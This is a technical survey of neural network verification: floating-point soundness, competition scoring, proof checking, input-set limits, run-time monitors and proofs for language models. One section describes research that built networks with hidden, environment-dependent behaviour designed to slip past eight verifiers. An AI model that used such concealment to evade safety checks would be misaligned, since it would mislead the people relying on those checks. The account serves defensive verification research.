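The soundness proofs for bound propagation and branch and bound assume exact real arithmetic and a correct implementation. Actual verifiers are floating-point programs, often run on graphics processors, and may meet neither assumption. The deployed network also runs in floating point, so its outputs differ slightly from those of the function in the proof.

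### Rounding and the order of addition

A single-precision number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but not 16,777,217. Suppose a neuron adds 16,777,216, then 1, then −16,777,216. The exact sum is 1. In single precision, the first addition rounds back to 16,777,216, so the result is 0. If the computer adds the two large numbers first, the result is 1. Double precision gives 1 in either order. If a classifier picks class 1 when this sum exceeds 0.5, its label depends on the precision and the order of addition.

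Few trained networks contain such extreme weights, but smaller errors accumulate. Each single-precision operation can have a relative error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. For a neuron that adds 1,000 products whose absolute values total 100, the worst-case error is about 1,000 × 6 × 10⁻⁸ × 100 = 0.006. Errors of this size could reverse the order of two class scores that differ by 0.001.

The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once. *TAO* (2025) also lists scheduling and merging several operations into one GPU program as reasons that results vary.

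### Verified networks that misbehaved

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that floating-point error can invalidate published guarantees. Jia and Rinard found inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims for an already trained network. They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results.

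In 2021, Dániel Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a verifier's mixed-integer solver. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity tried the same attack on other tools. It worked on three verifiers that rely on optimisation, but not on DeepPoly, DeepZ or the double-precision version of β-CROWN.

Szász and colleagues then showed that a verifier can correctly bound a network's outputs in exact arithmetic and still miss how the deployed network behaves. They altered an MNIST classifier so that its behaviour depended on the environment it ran in. With one software library on an ordinary processor, one version classified 98.11% of test images correctly when given one at a time, but 0.11% when given in batches of ten.

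They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations, and every configuration missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the altered networks. In one of these networks, the behaviour never appeared in the eight environments they tried, although adding the numbers in a different order would trigger it. Because they designed the networks to mislead verifiers, the results don't show how often ordinary networks misbehave. The risk is greatest when a network comes from a supplier the user has no reason to trust.

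### Outward rounding and safety margins

A verifier can protect its own bounds from rounding error by outward rounding: it rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In single precision, outward rounding gives 16,777,216 + 1 a lower bound of 16,777,216 and an upper bound of 16,777,218. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives the interval [0, 2], which contains both the exact result, 1, and the single-precision result, 0.

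This covers the deployed network only if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order. If it cancels the large numbers first, it gets [1, 1], which is correct for the exact sum but misses the deployed network's 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds and zonotopes both have this weakness when the order is unknown. They suspect that finding the order with the most extreme result is NP-hard, so they expect practical verifiers to need strong assumptions about deployment, such as a fixed order and precision. They also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which can bound the rounding error.

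PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on a CPU. Tsao and Talbot (2026), in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, explain that the GPU version has no such guarantee because the PyTorch library doesn't let programs control the direction of rounding. PyRAT's team chose a GPU machine for the 2026 competition, so the guarantee may not cover its results there.

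Outward rounding can also be slow. Tsao and Talbot ran several verifiers on nine instances from SAT ReLU, the benchmark of encoded 3-SAT formulas, with a limit of five minutes each and without the attacks that normally look for counterexamples first. The CPU version of PyRAT finished only one instance, which they attribute to frequent switching between rounding modes. The GPU version of PyRAT and α,β-CROWN on a CPU each reported two false specifications as proved. α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 competition, where it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver. Tsao and Talbot's own solver, JET, which rounds outward on a GPU, gave no wrong answers but finished only two instances.

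A safety margin is a simpler remedy. Suppose rounding changes each class score by at most η for every input in the region. The difference between two scores can change by at most 2η, so a proof that the exact difference always exceeds 2η also covers the deployed network. For a Lipschitz certificate, the margin m at the centre is also computed in floating point, which can add another 2η of error, so the certified radius shrinks from m/(√2L) to (m − 4η)/(√2L). With m = 0.2, L = 1 and η = 0.001, it falls from 0.141 to 0.139. The hard part is proving that η is large enough for the hardware and software in use.

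### The counterexample rule in VNN-COMP 2026

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to judge. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the specification's constraints to within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changes the problem, because relaxing the constraints can make a true specification false.

The two-neuron network satisfies the specification that its output y is at most 2 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At x₁ = 1.00001 and x₂ = 0, just outside that range, y is 2.00002. A rule that tolerates input errors of 0.0001 would accept this point as a counterexample, and a tool that had correctly proved the specification would appear to be wrong.

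In 2026, the organisers therefore allowed no tolerance on inputs. They ran each submitted input through a fixed version of the ONNX Runtime software on a CPU and sorted the results as follows:

- If the output violated the specification exactly, the counterexample was correct, and any tool that had claimed a proof lost points.
- If the output missed a violation by at most 10⁻⁴, the counterexample earned full points but did not count against tools that had claimed a proof.
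- Otherwise, the tool that submitted the counterexample lost points.

The second category exists because a verifier and the reference software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Two tools can therefore give opposite answers and both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, since the reference run is itself a floating-point calculation.

### What the error counts show

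Eight of the 13 tools received penalties in the regular track, which the organisers counted under the heading of incorrect results or missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
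| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distribution shifts, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generation |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The safeNLP benchmark contains 1,080 specifications for small networks that classify sentences, so a single recurring fault there can produce many penalties.

The category combines two faults. One is a false proof, which could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network. The other is a "violated" verdict without a valid counterexample, though the verdict may still be correct. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and Agate received no credit for any of them. Many of its 955 penalties may therefore be for correct verdicts. The totals don't separate the two faults for NeuralSAT, nnenum or α,β-CROWN, so they can't be used to rank these tools by soundness.

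A low penalty count is also weak evidence of soundness, because the organisers can reject a false proof only if some tool finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports "proved" if none of the outputs it finds violates the specification. Its developer acknowledges that these results are unsound, but the organisers credited it with 204 proofs and gave it only two penalties.

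### Benchmarks with known answers

In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, and no participant found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) cite this case as a reason to build benchmarks whose answers are known in advance.

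They trained 26 small networks with two objectives. The first made the network misclassify chosen points by a small margin, and the second used adversarial training to make it robust everywhere else. They then ran strong attacks and kept only the 206 counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. In two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were on average less than 0.001 from the decision boundary. They also included ordinary instances, so developers could not assume every specification was false.

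The benchmark exposed false proofs by three of the four verifiers tested. When splitting neurons, α,β-CROWN falsely reported proofs of all ten specifications with hidden counterexamples for two networks that use average pooling, which replaces patches of an image with their averages. NeuralSAT made the same mistake. Both tools used the auto_LiRPA library, which wrongly treated the distance between neighbouring patches as always equal to their width. Its developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Comparing the two tools' answers would not have revealed the bug, because both tools shared it.

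The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on two vision transformers and a network with tanh activations. Its developers suspect the connection to the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT gave no false proofs on the networks it supported.

Kaulen and colleagues report that every instance in the 2025 competition's version of SoundnessBench had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 version also includes true specifications, and several tools proved 14 of them.

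Edoardo Manino built the SAT ReLU benchmark from 50 logical formulas with a solution and 50 without, so the correct answers are known. It is a demanding test of rounding because every valid solution makes one output exactly zero, the highest value that the specification allows. If rounding makes a verifier's lower bound on that output slightly too high, the verifier can wrongly exclude the only counterexamples. The organisers plan to explore using such known answers to judge future competitions.

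Developers can also test a verifier by checking its internal bounds. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the resulting values lie within the bounds it computed. A value outside the bounds reveals an error even if the specification is true.

### Proofs that another program can check

Users can check a counterexample themselves, but they usually have to trust a verifier's result that none exists. A proof-producing verifier also outputs a record of the steps behind its result, which a separate program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) describes such a proof as a tree of cases, each ending in a contradiction between linear constraints.

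For the specification y ≤ 2, the tree can have four cases, one for each way the two neurons can be active or inactive. When both are active, y = 2x₁. Because x₁ is at most 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts the assumption that some input gives y > 2. The other cases end in similar contradictions. The checker only has to repeat the arithmetic, which requires no division, and confirm that the cases cover every possibility. If rounding led the verifier to a false contradiction, the check fails and the user gets a warning.

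The proofs can be extremely large. A method that always produced short ones would show that NP = coNP, settling a major open question in complexity theory. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove facts the verifier learned but the proof doesn't need. The best algorithm made proofs 37% to 82% smaller and cut checking time by 30% to 88%, but verification took 7% to 20% longer.

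A proof checker can have bugs too, but it is much simpler than a verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) argues that this makes it a more realistic target for formal verification. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a checker written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover. This checker uses arbitrary-precision numbers to avoid rounding, which makes it slower than the existing C++ checker. Verification of the checker itself was not yet complete.

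Ladner and colleagues describe a long-term goal of requiring proofs from all competition tools. But even a correctly checked proof normally applies to the network computed in exact arithmetic, so it doesn't remove the need to account for rounding in deployment.

### Proofs about secret networks

Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that its network passed a certification procedure without revealing the weights. The cryptography uses whole numbers in a finite field, where arithmetic wraps around at a fixed size, so programs must represent fractions with a limited number of digits. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng and colleagues, 2026) points out that this loses more precision than ordinary floating point, and that earlier protocols did not account for the effect on soundness.

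Suppose a specification requires an output of at least 1, and the exact lower bound is 0.996. With two decimal places, rounding to the nearest value gives 1.00, which produces a false proof. Rounding down gives 0.99, which correctly leaves the specification unproven.

Azkaban performs sound interval analysis in this arithmetic, with special procedures for division and for the weighted sums in each layer. It supports feedforward and convolutional networks. Das and colleagues report that it certifies individual fairness up to two orders of magnitude faster than the previous best protocol. They believe it is the first system to certify robustness in zero knowledge.

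## Which inputs and environments a guarantee covers

Even a proof free of rounding errors and software faults covers only the inputs and environments written into it. Its logical form is always the same:

for every input x in X and every environment e in E, the specification holds.

For an image classifier, X may be a small ball around one photograph. For a closed loop, X is the set of starting states, and E contains the plant equations, disturbances, sensor model and timing.

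A proof for X and E also holds for any subsets of them, and proofs for two boxes together cover their union, which is why splitting works. But a proof gives no information about how the system behaves outside X or E. A mistake in defining X can make a proof worthless. If someone enters a lower limit that is above the upper limit, X is empty and every specification holds trivially.

### Why input sets are small

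Larger sets loosen the bounds and slow down verification, as Reluplex's running times on ACAS Xu showed.

Images are also hard to specify because a verifier needs the input set as inequalities or as the output of a function, and nobody has such a description of, say, all realistic photographs in which a classifier should recognise a stop sign. A box around all these photographs would contain far too much. For example, any box that contains a photograph and its negative also contains a uniform grey image, which has nothing to recognise. Most specifications therefore describe the neighbourhood of a known input with a known answer.

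The 2026 verification competition shows how this works out in practice. The table uses the benchmark descriptions collected by Ladner and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Parameters | What the input set allows |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | changes to anything from one pixel to the whole photograph |
| MetaRoom | 466,000 to 7.4 million | camera moves of about 10⁻⁵ metres |
| Aircraft component wear | 60,000 to 262,000 | changes of 5% to 40% in 2 to 16 sensor readings |
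| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changes of up to 1/255 in every colour value |
| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | every state in a bounded space with two to six variables |

MetaRoom tests whether an indoor robot's image classifier keeps its label when the camera moves. Hanjiang Hu and colleagues, who designed it, compute the images from a dense three-dimensional scan. Each specification covers camera movements of up to about 10⁻⁵ metres, a tenth of the thickness of a sheet of paper, in either direction along one axis, or rotations of up to about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ degrees in either direction around one axis. Covering 1 centimetre along one axis would take 500 specifications. Covering 1 centimetre along all three axes and 1 degree of rotation around each would take about 10¹⁸, even if combined movements were no harder to verify than single ones.

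The specification adds to the difficulty by giving each of the image's 5,376 colour values its own range, even though a single number describes the camera's movement. The input set X therefore contains many images that no camera position would produce, and the verifier has to prove the label for those too.

The vision transformers have few parameters and only two or three layers, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Their designers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with a simpler operation. At a radius of 1/255, raising every colour value in an image by 2 on the 0 to 255 scale takes the image outside X.

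Much larger input sets are practical only when a few inputs describe the whole situation, as in cersyve and the seventh ACAS Xu specification. These sets leave fewer gaps between proofs.

### How the environment changes the verdict

In the 2026 ARCH competition, tools that modeled the controller's timing differently gave opposite results for the same pendulum and controller. The pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright, and the controller must keep its angle between 0 and 1 radian from 0.5 to 1 second after the start. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved this for a controller that reads the state every 0.05 seconds. The fourth tool, immrax, models the controller as reacting continuously, and it found a violation. Sasaki and colleagues report that a simulation from the upper corner of the starting set fails to reach the safe range in time.

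Both verdicts can be correct, because the two analyses use different environment classes. The system ẋ = u with the controller u = −x, starting at x = 1, shows how continuous feedback can do worse. If the controller reads the state once and holds its action for half a second, x falls to 0.5. If it reacts continuously, its action weakens as x shrinks, and x falls only to exp(−0.5), or about 0.61. A specification that requires x to be below 0.55 after half a second therefore holds for the sampled controller but not for the continuous one.

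The pendulum's equations also assume zero friction and a gravitational acceleration of 1, whereas the value on Earth is about 9.8 metres per second squared. Earth's gravity would pull the pendulum away from upright almost ten times as strongly, and the published proofs don't cover that case.

The environment can also include people, such as the pilot in the VerticalCAS benchmark. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration, but found a violation if the pilot always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together. Both cases used the same network, aircraft and starting states.

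### Standing in for a camera

A controller that steers from camera images has thousands of inputs, and the plant equations have to determine what the camera sees. One solution is to train a generative network that turns a state into an image. The verifier then analyses the generator and the controller as a single network:

state and latent variables → generated image → steering command.

A competition benchmark uses this construction for an aircraft that taxis along a centre line. The combined network has only four inputs, two for the aircraft's sideways position and heading and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 representing changes in the surroundings. The task is to prove that the steering command stays within a margin of a simple linear formula in each region of the state space. Stanley Bak and colleagues used such formulas to make the closed loop easier to analyse.

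The proof covers a wide range of positions, but it assumes that the generator can produce every image the real camera might take. If a shadow or a patch of snow never appears in the generated images, the proof doesn't cover it. Even for an ordinary scene, a real image will differ slightly from the closest generated one. We could cover the difference by adding a small ball around every generated image, but this would bring back the thousands of pixel dimensions that the generator removed.

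Another benchmark checks the generator itself. The generator produces an image of a vehicle at a requested distance, a second network estimates the distance from that image, and the specification requires the two distances to agree. This check can expose an unreliable generator, but both networks may have learned the same mistake, so agreement doesn't prove that the images resemble a real road.

For a similar taxiing problem, Lin and colleagues instead leave out the images and assume that the estimated state equals the true state plus an error within fixed bounds. They argue that this loses no generality, since the bounds can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs in use. But someone has to establish how large that is, and a finite set of test images can't do so, for the same reason that a finite set of transitions can't bound a learned model's error.

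Very wide bounds on the estimation error can make the proof impossible. If the estimate is always 3 metres off to one side, a controller that steers the estimate to zero will hold the aircraft 3 metres from the centre line. A specification that allows only 2 metres is therefore false for any set of errors that includes this constant error. Lin and colleagues leave more detailed models of perception, including generative networks, to future work.

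### Learned shifts, sentences and families of environments

Generative networks can also model changes to familiar images. In a benchmark from the Marabou verifier project, a generator takes a handwritten digit and a point in a latent space and produces a slanted version of the digit. The verifier must prove that a classifier recognises every image generated from a ball of latent points. Such a proof can cover larger and more natural changes than one for a small pixel radius. Applying it to real handwriting assumes that the ball contains the slants that occur there, and the proof doesn't cover other changes, such as a thicker pen.

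Input sets for text have to be built differently because there is no natural radius to set around a sentence. The safeNLP benchmark includes a classifier that detects when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. Its designers generate variants of a question by changing characters, replacing words and rephrasing the whole sentence. A language model converts each variant into 30 numbers, called its embedding, and the input set is the smallest box that contains all the embeddings.

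A proof then covers every variant the designers generated, but it covers other paraphrases only if their embeddings also fall inside the box. The box may also contain sentences with a different meaning, for which the required answer would be wrong. The proof applies only to the classifier, which has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and not to the much larger model that computes the embeddings.

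We can also widen E directly by treating the environment's features as unknowns. Ul Ain, Kole and colleagues do this for a drone mission in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack*. Their solver searches for an arrangement of obstacles, no-fly zones and altitude limits in which some flight violates the mission's requirements. If the solver proves that none exists, the mission succeeds in every permitted arrangement, whereas testing could only check a sample of them.

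The result still depends on the limits that define the family, such as the size of the airspace and the number of obstacles. It also assumes that a simple model with stepwise motion and battery use represents the real drone well enough. Ul Ain and colleagues check the mission's logic, which contains no neural network. Adding a network that detects obstacles from images would bring back the problem of modelling a camera.

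### Checking the assumptions while the system runs

A run-time monitor checks whether the current situation is still inside X and E. If it isn't, the monitor hands control to a simpler fallback, such as braking. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* reviews 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025. Two of its eight categories are run-time verification and shielding, in which a separate component blocks or replaces unsafe actions.

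Some assumptions are easy to monitor, such as a bound of 0.1 metres on the error in a learned model's prediction of the next position. A monitor can compare each predicted position with the measured one. If they differ by 0.5 metres and the sensor is accurate, the bound is false. A small difference shows only that the bound held for that step.

The fallback must also have enough time to work. The braking car from the earlier example needs a gap of more than 10 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s. If the monitor takes half a second to detect a problem and start braking, the gap shrinks by another 5 metres, so the monitor has to start responding before the gap falls to 15 metres. A guarantee for a monitored system therefore also assumes that the monitor detects every relevant departure in time and that the fallback is safe from every state in which it may take over.

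Membership is much harder to check for images. A new photograph will almost never lie within 1/255 of one in the test set, so a monitor that accepted only images inside verified balls would reject nearly all new photographs. A verifier could instead check a ball around each new photograph as it arrives. This can prove that the label stays the same throughout the ball, but not that the label is correct. For example, a classifier may label every image in a ball around a photograph of a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

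With a generative model, the monitor would have to search for a permitted latent input that produces an image close to the one from the camera, and failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

Newcomb and Ochoa list limited real-world validation as a persistent gap in the field. This gap matters especially for monitors, because simulated tests may leave out the same unexpected conditions that the original proof left out.

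### Language models

Work on language models in 2026 covers small models, single layers or very small changes. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) includes an early experiment on a character-level Mamba model, which reads text recurrently instead of using attention. The experiment allowed one character's embedding, 1,024 characters before the prediction, to change in 16 directions. A method that carried its errors as intervals certified radii between 0.024 and 0.057 in about 280 seconds. A zonotope method certified radii between 0.060 and 0.080, but took 1,661 seconds.

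*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to all 12 layers of OpenAI's 124-million-parameter GPT-2 (2019). For 20 of 50 test inputs, the method certified that the predicted next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same within a radius of 0.002 in embedding space. The method multiplies a computed quantity by a safety factor. A factor of 2 removed the unsound results seen with a smaller factor, and 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model found no further errors. These checks don't prove that the factor is always large enough, so the certificates lack the guarantee of a sound over-approximation.

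Embeddings of different tokens usually lie much further apart than 0.002, so a ball of that radius around a sentence's embeddings seldom contains any other sentence. The certificate shows that the model's calculation is stable within that ball, but it usually doesn't cover any rewording of the sentence.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, use input sets that do contain other sentences. For each word, they take the smallest convex set containing the embeddings of its synonyms, then combine these sets to cover every combination of synonyms. They bound how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a layer's activity can differ from the actual activity. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes this activity through a short list of features with human-readable labels. The bound matters because a safety auditor might use these labels to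 detect a dangerous request.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the proved bound on the difference was typically below 1 in every coordinate. The bounds were larger in later layers, but attacks also found larger real differences there, so loose bounds can't explain the whole increase. Training the autoencoder on sets of inputs reduced the bound by about 90% at one layer. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features could be proved to remain among the strongest for all permitted inputs.

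Each of these proofs covers a single layer. Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they build a new set at each layer from the activity of perturbed inputs instead of propagating the original synonym set. The new set is not guaranteed to contain the activity for every combination of synonyms. A proof for the whole model would have to propagate the original set through all the attention layers.

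Memory is one obstacle to doing this. Standard bound propagation keeps all the weights and the coefficients of its linear bounds on a single graphics processor, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026). The paper adapts methods for training large models to divide the weights and coefficients among several processors. The NeuralSAT team is also developing ZonoGPT, a way of representing sets aimed at large GPT models.

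More memory won't help prove a specification that is false. When Ladner and Althoff replaced a single word with a synonym, GPT-2's predicted next token changed for 21% of the sentences. Some of these changes may be harmless, because a different next word can continue the sentence equally well. A useful safety specification would have to distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones, but nobody has a formula for "dangerous text", just as nobody has one for "realistic image".

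### The dispute over proofs for advanced AI

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for basing the safety of much more capable AI on proofs. They suggested using AI to turn what a neural network has learned into ordinary code, then proving that the code meets a specification. A small, simple program can check the proof, so people wouldn't have to trust the AI that found it.

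In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues developed a broader framework in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Clark Barrett, one of the creators of Reluplex, was among the co-authors. The framework has three parts:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in the world model.

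The world model corresponds to E, so the certificate is only as reliable as the model. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a related programme directed by Dalrymple. Its original plan was to build "gatekeepers" that check the actions of AI systems in particular applications, such as running an electricity grid.

Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Proving that a DNA synthesis machine can never make anything harmful, for example, would require a model that predicts the effects of any DNA sequence on the human body. No such model exists, and even a perfect one would need detailed measurements of the current state of the world. He doubted that AI would soon remove these obstacles, because they come from the complexity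 of biology and society as well as the difficulty of finding proofs.

Supporters of the framework, including its co-author Nora Ammann, reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. Engineers design bridges and aircraft with approximate models and add margins for what the models leave out. A world model can likewise include a range of possible behaviours instead of a single prediction. It can also cover one application at a time, with a monitor that switches to a fallback when observations contradict the model.

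In aviation, Teuber and colleagues showed with their proofs for intruder aircraft in level flight that strong guarantees are possible when a few equations describe the situation. But when they let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples, which exposed a danger that the narrower proofs had excluded by assumption. To prove a similar guarantee for a system that talks to people or designs organisms, we would first have to know which possibilities to include.

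Specifications depend on the world model too. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "the robot never enters the conference room while it is occupied". The formula for this requirement combines simple true-or-false statements about each state, including whether the room is occupied. The formula is easy to write, but a real robot has to use its sensors to determine whether the room is occupied. For a requirement such as "cause no serious harm", people disagree even about which facts are relevant.

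Ranges and margins resolve Dickson's objection only for uncertainties that someone has thought to include. So far, the evidence supports guarantees for specific applications with well-understood physics, but no comparable result exists for a general-purpose AI system acting in an open environment.

### Proofs about ordinary code

Proofs about ordinary programs can cover far more inputs. A proof that a sorting function works can apply to every finite list, so it doesn't need a formula for which lists are realistic. Because the programming language defines exactly what each step does, the proof can show that the function sorts an empty list correctly, and that if it handles lists of length n, it also handles lists of length n + 1.

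The guarantee still holds only for a class of environments, but that class is defined mostly by the compiler, operating system and hardware. Engineers can verify some of these too. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* adds cryptographic libraries and operating systems as examples, but notes that even experts find such proofs slow and error-prone to write.

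AI is changing how much code is written and how much work proofs take. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code wrote programs together with proofs in Lean, a language whose checker accepts only valid proofs. On problems with consistent premises, it completed the whole process 98.1% of the time. Anthropic also used a team of AI agents to write a much larger Lean proof, of Fermat's Last Theorem, in just under two weeks.

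A proof can pass checking even if the specification is wrong. If we require only that a sorting function's output is in order, a function that always returns an empty list passes. We also have to require that the output contains the same items as the input. In the Claude Code study, 98.8% of the specifications Claude Code wrote were arguably valid, but the benchmark's automatic comparison accepted only 81.3%. For Fermat's Last Theorem, a separate program confirmed that the proved statement matched the one in Lean's standard mathematical library.

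Proofs about code can also strengthen systems that contain neural networks. A team could prove that, for every possible sequence of measurements, a car's monitor starts the brakes whenever the measured gap falls below the limit. The proof would not cover the accuracy of the measurements, which would depend on the sensor and on any network that interprets its signal.
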